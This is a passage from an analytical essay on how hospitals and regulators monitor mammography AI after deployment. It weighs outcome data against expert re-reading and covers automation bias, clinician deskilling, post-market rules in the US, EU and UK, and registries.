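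How much expert work outcome monitoring saves therefore depends on which experts produce the outcome. The saving is large in breast screening. The programme of 100,000 would still need radiologists and pathologists to examine the roughly 2,000 women it recalls each year and to diagnose women who come in with a lump, but nobody would need to read the other 98,000 mammograms. The radiologists and pathologists also have evidence the AI did not, such as an ultrasound scan or a tissue sample.

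An outcome is most independent when the AI's decision does not affect it and recording it takes no special skill. Balcarcel and colleagues borrow a distinction from the historian Yuval Noah Harari between systems that are unaffected by predictions and systems that react to them. Forecasts do not affect rain, so a weather service can check its AI with a rain gauge, and no forecaster has to agree with the result. But a forecast that oil prices will rise can lead people to buy oil at once, which pushes the price up.

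An AI that reads biopsies is at the other extreme, because a pathologist's opinion is normally the standard against which others are scored. If the AI replaces the pathologist, no later tissue test will settle whether it was right. The only outcomes left to monitor are whether the cancer returns and whether the patient dies. If the AI wrongly reports cancer in a healthy woman, she has surgery, the cancer never returns, and she is recorded as cured. The error would be found only if a pathologist examined the same tissue.

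## How good expert re-reading is, and whether it can be kept up

A second pathologist who examined that tissue might disagree with the first. In a 2015 *JAMA* study, Joann Elmore and colleagues gave 115 American pathologists sets of 60 breast biopsies and compared their diagnoses with the consensus of three specialists. The pathologists agreed with the consensus on 96% of invasive cancers, 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ and 48% of samples with atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise a woman's risk of it. When some of the pathologists diagnosed the same slides again months later, they repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of samples with atypia.

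An expert re-reading an AI's borderline biopsies would therefore often disagree with a colleague, or with her own earlier opinion, whether or not the AI was right.

Experts can also disagree widely about mammograms. In a 1994 study by Elmore and others, ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms. Depending on the radiologist, 74% to 96% of the women with cancer would have had immediate further tests, as would 11% to 65% of the women without it. The set contained a much higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees, which probably made the radiologists more likely to order further tests. In a 2026 British study, six of ten screening readers marked a suspicious area on one healthy woman's mammogram, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

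In routine screening, readers seem to agree much more often, because they clear nearly every woman. If two readers each recall 40 women in 1,000 and have 15 of them in common, they agree on 95% of the mammograms. But two people who each picked 40 women at random would agree on about 92%. The two readers also agree on only 15 of the 65 women whom at least one of them recalled.

Radiologists also often fail to persuade colleagues about the cases they flag. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial of about 55,000 women, clinicians recalled 57.2% of the cases that both radiologists had flagged but 14.2% of those that only one had flagged, according to the trade publication DOTmed.

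Differences between reviewers affect any service that uses re-reading to track its AI. Suppose a radiologist re-reads 1,000 of the AI's all-clears a month and would recall 2% of the women. If a colleague who would recall 5% takes over, disagreements with the AI rise from 20 a month to 50, although the AI has not changed. The service needs to know how each reviewer performs on cases with known outcomes before it can interpret the reviews.

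### What random re-reading finds

Like outcome monitoring, re-reading a random sample of all-clears is limited by the small number of events. There are 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and 20% to 30% of these cancers are visible on the earlier mammogram, so 1,000 all-clears contain on average about 0.4 to 0.5 visible misses. The table uses the midpoint, 0.45, and assumes that the reviewer finds every visible cancer. Its hours are based on the reading speeds in PRAIM.

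| All-clears re-read | Visible misses, sound AI | Visible misses, AI that misses twice as many | Chance of seeing none with the faulty AI | Radiologist hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 41% | 11–19 |
| 5,000 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 1% | 54–93 |
| 22,000 | 10 | 20 | almost zero | 240–410 |
| 98,050 | 44 | 88 | almost zero | 1,060–1,820 |

A sample of 1,000 images is nearly useless. By the formula used earlier for interval cancers, detecting a doubling with 80% power requires an expected count of about 10, which means about 22,000 images. Because outcome monitoring also counts the invisible cancers, it needs about 76,000 screens to detect the same fault, and a wait of two and a half years.

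The service gets the answer sooner if it re-reads a larger share of its all-clears. It would reach 22,000 in under three months by re-reading every one, but re-reading one in ten would take more than two years and lose most of the advantage in speed.

Reviewers miss some visible cancers. In a test where 40 of 60 women had cancer, the ten British readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI had missed. At that rate, the service would have to re-read about 31,000 images to detect a doubling in missed cancers. Reviewers would probably find a smaller share when only one image in 2,200 shows a missed cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists found only 0.17 cancers per 1,000 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. At that yield, a service would have to re-read about 58,000 mammograms to detect the same change.

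False alarms are a bigger problem. In the British test of Google's AI, the first human reader had a specificity of 95.2%. A reviewer with the same specificity would flag about 1,060 of the 22,000 all-clears. About 10 of those women would have a visible cancer if the AI was sound, and about 20 if it was faulty. A faulty AI would therefore raise the total number of disagreements by around 1%, far less than it varies by chance. Reviewers might flag fewer than 1,060, because the AI has already removed the most suspicious images, but the ten extra cancers would still be hard to detect among several hundred false alarms.

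The service therefore has to settle the disagreements with further opinions, and then with scans and biopsies for women whose images still look suspicious. Even with expert re-reading, it ultimately needs a biopsy to establish whether the AI was wrong.

A second AI might do this job better than a radiologist. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a service in which an AI re-read mammograms that two radiologists had cleared, and an arbitrator reviewed the ones it flagged. It reports that this found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, with few extra recalls. That is several times what radiologists found among the mammograms tagged normal in PRAIM, though the two programmes differed in too many ways for a fair comparison. A second AI trained on similar images might also miss the same cancers as the first.

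### Reviewers who can see the AI's answer

A reviewer who knows what the AI decided may simply agree with it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly:

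| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study used a made-up AI that was wrong in 30% of cases, which no product on sale would be. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. But the effect is so large that much of it would probably remain in a more realistic test.

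*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), the study of the ten British readers, used a real AI product. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, a drop of between four and five cancers per reader.

The fall in detections may overstate the AI's influence. All the readers did the unaided round first, and in the second round they also cleared more of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, raising specificity from 21% to 39%. Deference to the AI cannot explain that rise, because the readers were overruling it. Perhaps they had become less inclined to recall anyone. The change in eye movements can hardly account for the loss of nearly half the detections, since readers looked at 0.44 spots per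 second on the missed cancers, compared with 0.47 without AI. They may have seen the tumours and decided that an unmarked shadow was harmless.

In other experiments, the bias is weaker or depends on experience. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make the errors it caused worse. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated brain scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

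Readers can also distrust an AI too much. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, clinicians recalled only 4.6% of the cases that the AI alone had flagged, a third of the rate for cases flagged by a single radiologist. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

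These results fit together if people are quicker to reject an AI's warning than its reassurance. A reader can examine the finding behind a false warning and dismiss it, but an all-clear gives them nothing specific to examine. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, experts in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were as easily misled as trainees when the AI wrongly downgraded a suspicious finding. This bias would particularly weaken checks on a sole reader, because re-reading is meant to catch false all-clears.

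An experiment by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, gives little support to his own advice that trainees read an image before seeing the AI's answer. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* he calls this the easiest protection against anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to an answer one has already seen. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that his team asked six radiologists to read 200 mammograms, after secretly shifting 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the AI's rating came first, the radiologists followed a wrong one in 65 of 180 cases. When it came after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to match a wrong rating in 61 of 180.

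A service should record the reviewer's answer before showing her the AI's, and judge the AI against that first answer, because she may change her mind once she sees the AI's. It should record both how suspicious she finds the image and how she would manage the patient. In a breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees who had chosen the right BI-RADS category still changed the patient's care to match a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

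Blinding also fails if the radiologist knows that she is reviewing only images the AI had cleared, because she then knows what it decided about each one. The service has to mix in images that the AI flagged, preferably including some with confirmed cancers, so that she has a reason to search every image.

Pesapane's team found that heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the AI, roughly halved both kinds of error. The radiologists always used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain part of the gain. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomised study in which explanations did not reduce the harm from biased predictions.

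Radiologists who are treating patients may still benefit from seeing AI results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists reading 150 mammograms had a higher average AUROC with AI support than without it.

### Do experts lose the skill?

The best-known evidence that doctors get worse after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark such growths in late 2021. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether it was done with AI. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the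 three months after.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were specialists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The rate fell at all four centres, and the decline remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

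But doctors did the two sets of colonoscopies under different conditions. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who see more patients may inspect each one more quickly, and the researchers had no record of how long the inspections took. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. The study also had no comparison group of centres without AI over the same months, which could have revealed a change that affected everyone. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, advised caution about blaming AI alone.

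The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% before its introduction. AI usually raises detection, so one would have expected the rate to rise if the patients and working conditions had stayed the same. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else had lowered detection in the later period. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

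A newer Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegians counted colonoscopies that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

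| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. Three of the six experienced doctors got better and three got worse.

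The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less attentive while AI is around and recover once it is gone. In doctors who averaged nearly 28 years' experience, a lapse in attention after three months seems more likely than a loss of skill. Such a lapse would also do less harm to a reviewer who always works without AI.

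However, the doctors in both studies kept doing colonoscopies throughout. If an AI became the sole reader of mammograms, most radiologists would stop reading them, and neither study tested what happens then. Trainees are probably the greater concern, because they would not have learned the skill in the first place. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* warns that a trainee whose AI points out the urgent findings never gets to search the image unprompted.

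### How much reading keeps a reader competent

Breast screening programmes set minimum workloads for their readers. The British programme expects each reader to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. American rules require 960 over two years, about a tenth of the British rate. The European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer suggests between 3,500 and 11,000 a year but rates the evidence as very uncertain. The gap between the British and American figures suggests that nobody knows exactly how much practice is enough.

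Even so, the British minimum gives a rough idea of how many readers the programme of 100,000 screens could keep in practice. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that triage in the Swedish MASAI trial cut radiologists' readings by 44.3%. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian calculation in which triage would cut readings by about 70%.

| Arrangement | Human readings per year | Readers at 5,000 each |
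|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 207,000 | 41 |
| AI triage as in the Swedish trial | 116,000 | 23 |
| AI triage with 70% fewer readings | 62,000 | 12 |
| AI as sole reader, 22,000 all-clears re-read | 22,000 | 4 |
| AI as sole reader, only interval cancers reviewed | about 200 | 0 |

Reviewing interval cancers to see which were visible earlier would not give even one radiologist enough reading to stay in practice. Re-reading 22,000 all-clears would give four radiologists enough, but the service would struggle if two of them retired.

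A radiologist who re-read only the AI's all-clears could meet the minimum workload every year and almost never see a cancer. Under double reading, 5,000 mammograms include about 25 cancers that the programme detects. Among 5,000 all-clears from a sound AI, about two have a visible cancer. The service would have to add known cancers from its archive to give her real practice.

### Letting the skill go, or keeping it on purpose

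Some people conclude that outcome monitoring must replace expert review because reviewers will lose their skill. Their strongest argument is that declining reviewers can make an AI look better than it is. Suppose reviewers find 70% of the visible misses in 22,000 all-clears. If a sound AI leaves 10 such misses, they find about 7. If the AI starts to miss twice as many while the reviewers' detection rate falls to 35%, they still find about 7, now out of 20, and the service sees no change. Interval cancers would still rise, because women with lumps go to the doctor however well anyone reads mammograms.

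But the evidence that experts lose their skill is too thin to support this inference, and it comes from doctors who used AI alongside their own work. How much skill they lose also depends on the service, which decides how many mammograms its radiologists read. A shortage of experts would not make outcomes arrive sooner or rare errors easier to see. In breast screening, outcomes could at least expose a serious fault eventually. Once pathologists had lost their skill, outcomes could not do the same for an AI that reads biopsies.

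Pesapane draws the opposite conclusion, that services should deliberately preserve reading skill. He wants doctors to know when to trust the AI's answer, but does not think they need to outperform it at detection, a contest he considers largely settled for narrow tasks. He suggests that they record every disagreement with the AI, so that after a year a department knows where its tool fails. This is sensible and takes little extra work while radiologists read the images anyway. If the AI is the sole reader, there are no disagreements to record unless the service pays for re-reading.

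That would take only a few hundred radiologist hours a year for 22,000 images, plus time to settle the false alarms. It is less clear whether it would preserve the readers' skill, since no study has followed readers who only reviewed an AI's work. Re-reading also helps less as the AI improves. If the AI finds 54% of cancers and a reader finds 44%, as in the British test, the reader will usually be the one who is wrong when they disagree about an image that shows cancer, although she will still catch some tumours that the AI missed.

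A service could measure how accurate its reviewers are, and whether they are getting worse, by hiding known cancers among the images they re-read. It would get most of those cancers from biopsies and the cancer registry, so it can't maintain good reviewers without recording outcomes. Even if it kept four reviewers skilled enough to check the AI, they couldn't replace it, because a service that had to withdraw the AI would need 41 readers to go back to double reading.

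## What regulators require and what monitoring is done

Cancer registry records can show that an AI misses more cancers than radiologists did only if someone links them to the AI's decisions and counts the missed cancers. The law gives part of this work to manufacturers, who must collect and act on data about a device's performance after sale, a duty called post-market surveillance. But the maker of a mammography AI does not treat the women screened and usually cannot see their later records, so it depends for this data on hospitals and screening programmes, which have fewer such duties.

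### The United States

American rules centre on individual events. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must report serious events too, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

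Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA may order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a product already on sale. But according to Coleman and Pencina's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has said that the agency cannot, on its own, oversee AI after it is sold.

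In September 2025, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) invited hospitals, manufacturers and others to describe how they monitor AI devices. The FDA asked how they balance human expert review against automated monitoring, what advantages and drawbacks each has in practice, and which methods work best for using clinical outcomes to update an AI. The agency said the document was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, and took comments until 1 December 2025.

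Next, in August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper covering only medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output. The paper proposes testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with benchmarks first and then confirmation in clinical conditions. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one option for the second stage is for clinicians to judge the device's answers. This expert review would take place before sale. After sale, the paper suggests monitoring in proportion to risk. The proposals do not commit the FDA to any action, and the agency had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS's *GenAI* described the responses.

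For an AI that only scores and marks mammograms, no general American rule in late 2026 requires anyone to track patients' outcomes or re-read cases.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European device law requires more of manufacturers. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, each must have a surveillance plan and actively gather data on its device in use. It must also update its clinical evidence with follow-up studies or justify not doing so. Makers of higher-risk devices must update a safety report at least once a year, and makers of medium-risk devices at least every two years. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, which is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a control chart.

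Article 72 of the EU's AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and lets device makers fold this into the surveillance they already do. The duty has not yet begun. A law amending the Act took effect in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, to AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to other high-risk uses.

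Neither European law specifies what the AI's answers should be compared with. A manufacturer could probably comply with both by comparing its AI's flags with radiologists' reports. Nothing obliges the manufacturer to count interval cancers, even if the AI reads scans alone.

Great Britain tightened its own surveillance rules for manufacturers in June 2025, along similar lines. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that, since October 2024, British hospitals have also had to keep a list of the software that helps to interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The list gives the maker, the product, the current version and the years in which staff installed the product and that version. It's a useful start for outcome monitoring, but a year is too coarse for software updated as often as the AI in the German study. A service that wanted to count interval cancers by version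 would need the exact dates or, better still, a record of the version used on each mammogram.

The College's March 2026 guidance goes further than the law. It recommends that a department list its AI devices, decide what to monitor, collect the data and act on problems. The department should name one person as responsible, track how often the AI and the radiologists disagree and, where possible, check the AI against pathology results or final outcomes, which are the College's preferred standard. The College recognises that hospitals need money, equipment and expertise to do this.

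| Rule | Who must act | Patient outcomes | Expert review of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event reporting | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Only deaths and serious injuries linked to a device | Not required |
| US Section 522 order | A manufacturer that receives an order | If the order asks for them | If the order asks for it |
| EU device law | Manufacturers | Clinical data required, but no set outcome | Not required |
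| EU AI Act, Article 72, from August 2028 for devices | Providers of high-risk AI | Performance data required, but no set outcome | Not required |
| British device rules | Manufacturers | Much as in EU device law | Not required |
| Royal College guidance (not law) | Hospital departments | Preferred | Accepted as a substitute |

### How much monitoring the records show

Dolin and colleagues cite the most quoted figure, that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after sale. It comes from a review of 692 devices that counted how many had a forward-looking surveillance study in their public approval documents. The figure could underestimate how many manufacturers monitor their products, since some may do so without mentioning it in those documents, but a documented plan also doesn't prove that anyone carried it out.

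Evidence from before and just after sale is thin too. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched the agency's summaries for trial registration numbers, and PubMed, a database of medical research, for studies of outcomes such as deaths and readmissions:

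| | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main result measured how patients fared | 3 | 0.2% |

The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, though its breakdown lists four as retrospective. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome measured was a substitute for patients' health, such as the AI's accuracy.

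The number of devices tested on outcomes is probably higher than three. The FDA's summary would not include a trial that began after the device was authorised, and the search terms did not include interval cancers, so the method could easily miss a study like the Swedish MASAI trial. Even if it missed ten such trials, about 99% of the devices would still not have been tested on outcomes.

Once a device is authorised, Abulibdeh and colleagues want regulators to require trials that enrol at least 2,000 patients and measure outcomes that matter to patients. A trial of 2,000 might be enough for an AI that guides treatment in intensive care, where bad outcomes are common, but it would be nearly worthless in breast screening, where 2,000 women would have three or four interval cancers in total.

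Recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a device, are another record of what happens after sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% had been recalled, nearly half of them within a year of authorisation. *Gaps in Clinical Data for FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in Applied Radiology, describes a second count, which found recalls of 43 devices, or 4.8%, on average 1.2 years after clearance. Faults found this early are unlikely to be a modest rise in missed cancers, because the follow-up period in breast screening would not yet have ended.

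### What is in the event reports

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE for reports from 2010 to 2023 on 823 AI devices and found 943. Two products account for 594 of these, or 63%. One identifies microbes in laboratory samples and the other is a home blood-sugar meter with an app. The text of the paper attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the four largest product categories in its table have only 776, or 82%. Either figure implies that most of the AI devices had no reports.

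The reports also lack much of the information an investigator would need. None gave the event's location, 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Two were classed as deaths, but neither attributed the death to the device.

Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, looked at software sold without a scanner or other hardware. It lists 244 such devices, in ten product categories, with no event report and no recall, including 32 that detect or diagnose lesions suspicious for cancer. The count may not be exact, because Babic and colleagues found two reports in one of the ten categories. The consultancy considers whether nobody uses the products, they never fail or nobody reports the failures, and concludes that the failures go unreported. That seems right, given the error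 rates that published studies find for the same kinds of software.

A product can have many reports because its maker looks for errors, so a long list is not a sign of a bad product. The maker of an AI that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from scans reviews its own cases and reports possible missed diagnoses to the FDA. Its category therefore has 137 reports in Hardian Health's table, while a competitor that never reviewed its cases would have none. MAUDE also doesn't record how many patients each device assessed, so nobody can turn the counts into rates.

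### Why a missed cancer rarely becomes a report

One of that company's reports shows what it takes for a missed diagnosis to reach the database. A patient with a negative result later developed serious chest pain. A new scan showed that the first result had been wrong, and doctors sent the patient for an urgent procedure. The company traced the error to one of its analysts, not to the software. The illness was easy to connect to the earlier test because it was the condition the test had ruled out.

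A woman with an interval cancer may find a lump eighteen months after her mammogram. Her doctor diagnoses and treats the cancer, and may have no reason to ask who or what read the image. If a radiologist does look back at the mammogram, the cancer usually turns out not to have been visible. Even if it was, the radiologist may still regard it as an ordinary miss, since screening is known to overlook some cancers and the AI's manufacturer never promised 100% sensitivity.

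This example uses invented numbers for the programme of 100,000 screens, with an AI as sole reader. The programme has 44 visible misses a year. If radiologists look back at half of them, and one review in ten leads to a report, the regulator gets about two reports a year. If the AI starts to miss twice as many, the regulator gets about four. Chance alone would produce four or more reports in nearly one year out of five even if the AI had not got worse, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from the reports, although 44 more women a year would have a false all-clear.

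Babic and colleagues think the problem is more basic than poor reporting. They imagine an AI that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. That isn't a malfunction, because the AI also gave a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, but no single case shows it, so there is no single event to report. A reporting system built for broken hip implants and faulty stents collects events one at a time, so it can't record a fault that shows only across many cases.

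The British definition of a reportable event is wider. The Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to report any event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A missed cancer qualifies, whether or not the software malfunctioned. But a doctor or radiologist still has to recognise the miss and link it to the AI.

Hardian Health suggests a button in the software for reporting errors, and says manufacturers should regularly review their own cases. Both would help with errors a user can see at the time, such as when the AI marks a harmless shadow. They would do little about false all-clears, because when the AI reads alone, no user looks at the image.

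### Registries

A registry that pools results from many hospitals avoids some of these problems, because it can collect every case and not just the ones that alarmed somebody. Several things go by that name, and most of them do not hold outcomes:

| Register | What it collects | Can it reveal a rise in missed cancers? |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE, United States | Reports of individual events | Hardly ever |
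| Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry | The AI's results and radiologists' final reports | Only those that radiologists notice |
| Royal College of Radiologists' AI registry, United Kingdom | Which hospitals use which AI devices | No, but it helps hospitals with the same AI find each other |
| Screening records linked to a cancer registry | Screens, recalls and cancers, including interval cancers | Yes, if the records show which AI read each mammogram |
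| The registry Coleman and Pencina propose | Errors, safety events and bad outcomes, pooled across hospitals | Yes, if hospitals learn of the cancers |

Coleman and Pencina's registry would connect health systems that use the same device. Software would search each hospital's electronic records for wrong outputs, safety events and undesirable outcomes, and send summary figures, without patients' names, to the shared registry. Analysts could then see whether one hospital's results differed from the others' and alert the manufacturer, the hospitals and the FDA. The registry is modeled on the FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which searches insurers' and hospitals' records mainly for the side effects of drugs. Coleman and Pencina want coalitions of hospitals, manufacturers and software companies to run the registry, and the FDA to set broad goals.

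Hospital electronic records are a weak source for monitoring mammography outcomes because a woman whose cancer is found between screens may go to a different hospital, which doesn't share its records with the first. A national cancer registry avoids this problem by recording her diagnosis wherever it happens. The English breast screening programme was using registry data to collect these interval cancers long before AI was used to read mammograms, and medical device law had little to do with it.

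Coleman and Pencina's registry would also be voluntary. They expect manufacturers to join because a device that fails can bring lawsuits and damage their reputation. They add that American manufacturers can often shift legal responsibility to the doctor who chose a device, but that this defence would not protect makers of AI too complex for a doctor to assess. The argument is reasonable, but the same incentives exist today and have led to very few reports. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from collecting evidence that could be used against them.

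### Which devices to monitor

Coleman and Pencina would limit such a registry to AI devices that are both unpredictable, meaning that the same input can produce different answers at different times, and whose errors carry a medium or high risk of harm to patients. They worry that an expensive surveillance system would delay useful products and favour rich hospitals over poor ones. For other devices, they consider ordinary safety rules enough.

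Devices that meet both conditions would get one of two kinds of check. If the AI varies because it keeps learning from new data, the maker would periodically retest it on the cases from its original FDA review, at longer intervals as long as the results stayed steady. If the variation is built into how the AI works, hospitals would monitor its results on real patients.

Some selection makes sense, because a single hospital has too few cases to detect a modest rise in interval cancers. Requiring every hospital to track outcomes for every AI it owns would create a lot of paperwork and little knowledge. But the first condition is a problem, because a mammography AI that the manufacturer has locked gives the same score to the same image every time and so counts as predictable. It would probably escape both kinds of check even as the sole reader of 100,000 mammograms a year.

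But most of the faults described so far did not come from changes in the AI. The mammography upgrade that tripled an AI's recall rate altered the images while the AI stayed the same. Rerunning that AI on its original test cases would have given the same results as before, because those images predated the upgrade. Coleman and Pencina recognize that local patients and procedures also affect performance, so they want hospitals to compare results. But their first condition would still exclude many of the devices for which the comparison matters.

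Babic and colleagues were not answering them, but two of their findings count against leaving "predictable" devices to the ordinary safety rules. In the United States those rules rely heavily on event reports, and a small number of reports does not show that a device is safe. One heart-rate alert system had only two reports, both about alerts that never reached staff. Babic and colleagues would instead have the makers of all AI devices tell the FDA every three months about major changes in their training data or in the conditions of use. This would be little enough work to require of every maker. It would have flagged the mammography upgrade only if the AI's maker had heard about it, and a different company may make the scanner.

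The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI uses another test, based on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach, so its appeal extends beyond cautious regulators. In mammography, the test would rank an AI that marks spots for a radiologist well below one that reads alone, even if both ran the same software. That seems the better order for deciding what to monitor, because nobody can catch the second AI's mistakes on the day.

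The choice of test will matter more if the FDA relaxes its checks before sale. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could be good for patients if the monitoring happens, but on the present record it mostly does not. A device that the chosen test wrongly left out would then get less scrutiny before sale and almost none after it.

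## Combining outcomes with a limited amount of expert review

Outcomes arrive late and do not show what caused a bad result, and radiologists have time to re-read only a small share of the images. The third position is that a small, well-chosen amount of expert reading can make up for most of what outcomes lack.

Venugopal and colleagues call their version "human on the loop". The AI works without anyone approving each case, software tracks its inputs and results, and people investigate when a measure crosses a set limit. They illustrate this with a triage AI and a single scanner. After a software update in week 6, the AI's results drifted past the limit in week 7. Staff looked for the cause and paused the AI while they fixed an image-preparation error, and its results returned to normal in week 10, without anyone having to wait for a diagnosis.

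The best argument for combining outcomes with expert review is that some combinations take little expert time. If an AI misses twice as many visible cancers, the total number of interval cancers rises by 25%, and detecting that rise takes about 76,000 screens. If radiologists sort the interval cancers and the service counts only the visible ones, the count doubles and about 23,000 screens are enough. The radiologists would examine only 40 to 50 old mammograms. Sorting mistakes would reduce the gain. Complete outcomes would still take two and a half years, and shortening that wait would require someone to re-read all-clears.

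### Re-reading the all-clears most likely to be wrong

A radiologist who re-reads randomly chosen all-clears finds a visible miss in about one in 2,200 images. Targeted sampling improves on this rate by choosing the images where the AI came closest to recalling the woman.

The programme of 100,000 screens has 35 to 53 visible misses a year. If half of them are among the 5% of all-clears with the highest AI scores, those roughly 4,900 images would contain 18 to 26 visible misses, compared with about 2 in the same number of images chosen at random. Reading the 4,900 images would take 50 to 90 radiologist hours at the speeds in the German study PRAIM. Women whose images looked suspicious could have further tests within weeks, so the reading would help patients directly as well as check the AI.

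The assumption is a guess, and the data support it indirectly at best. In the study where 39.4% of the women with an interval cancer had previously received the AI's highest risk score, the scores may have helped identify cancers that people miss. But an AI reading alone would have recalled many of those women. Its all-clears would exclude the highest scores, and the cancers it still missed might be spread much more evenly over the rest. A service could test this by running the AI on archived mammograms for which radiologists have already classified the interval cancers, and counting how many of the visible misses fall in the top 5% of the AI's all-clears.

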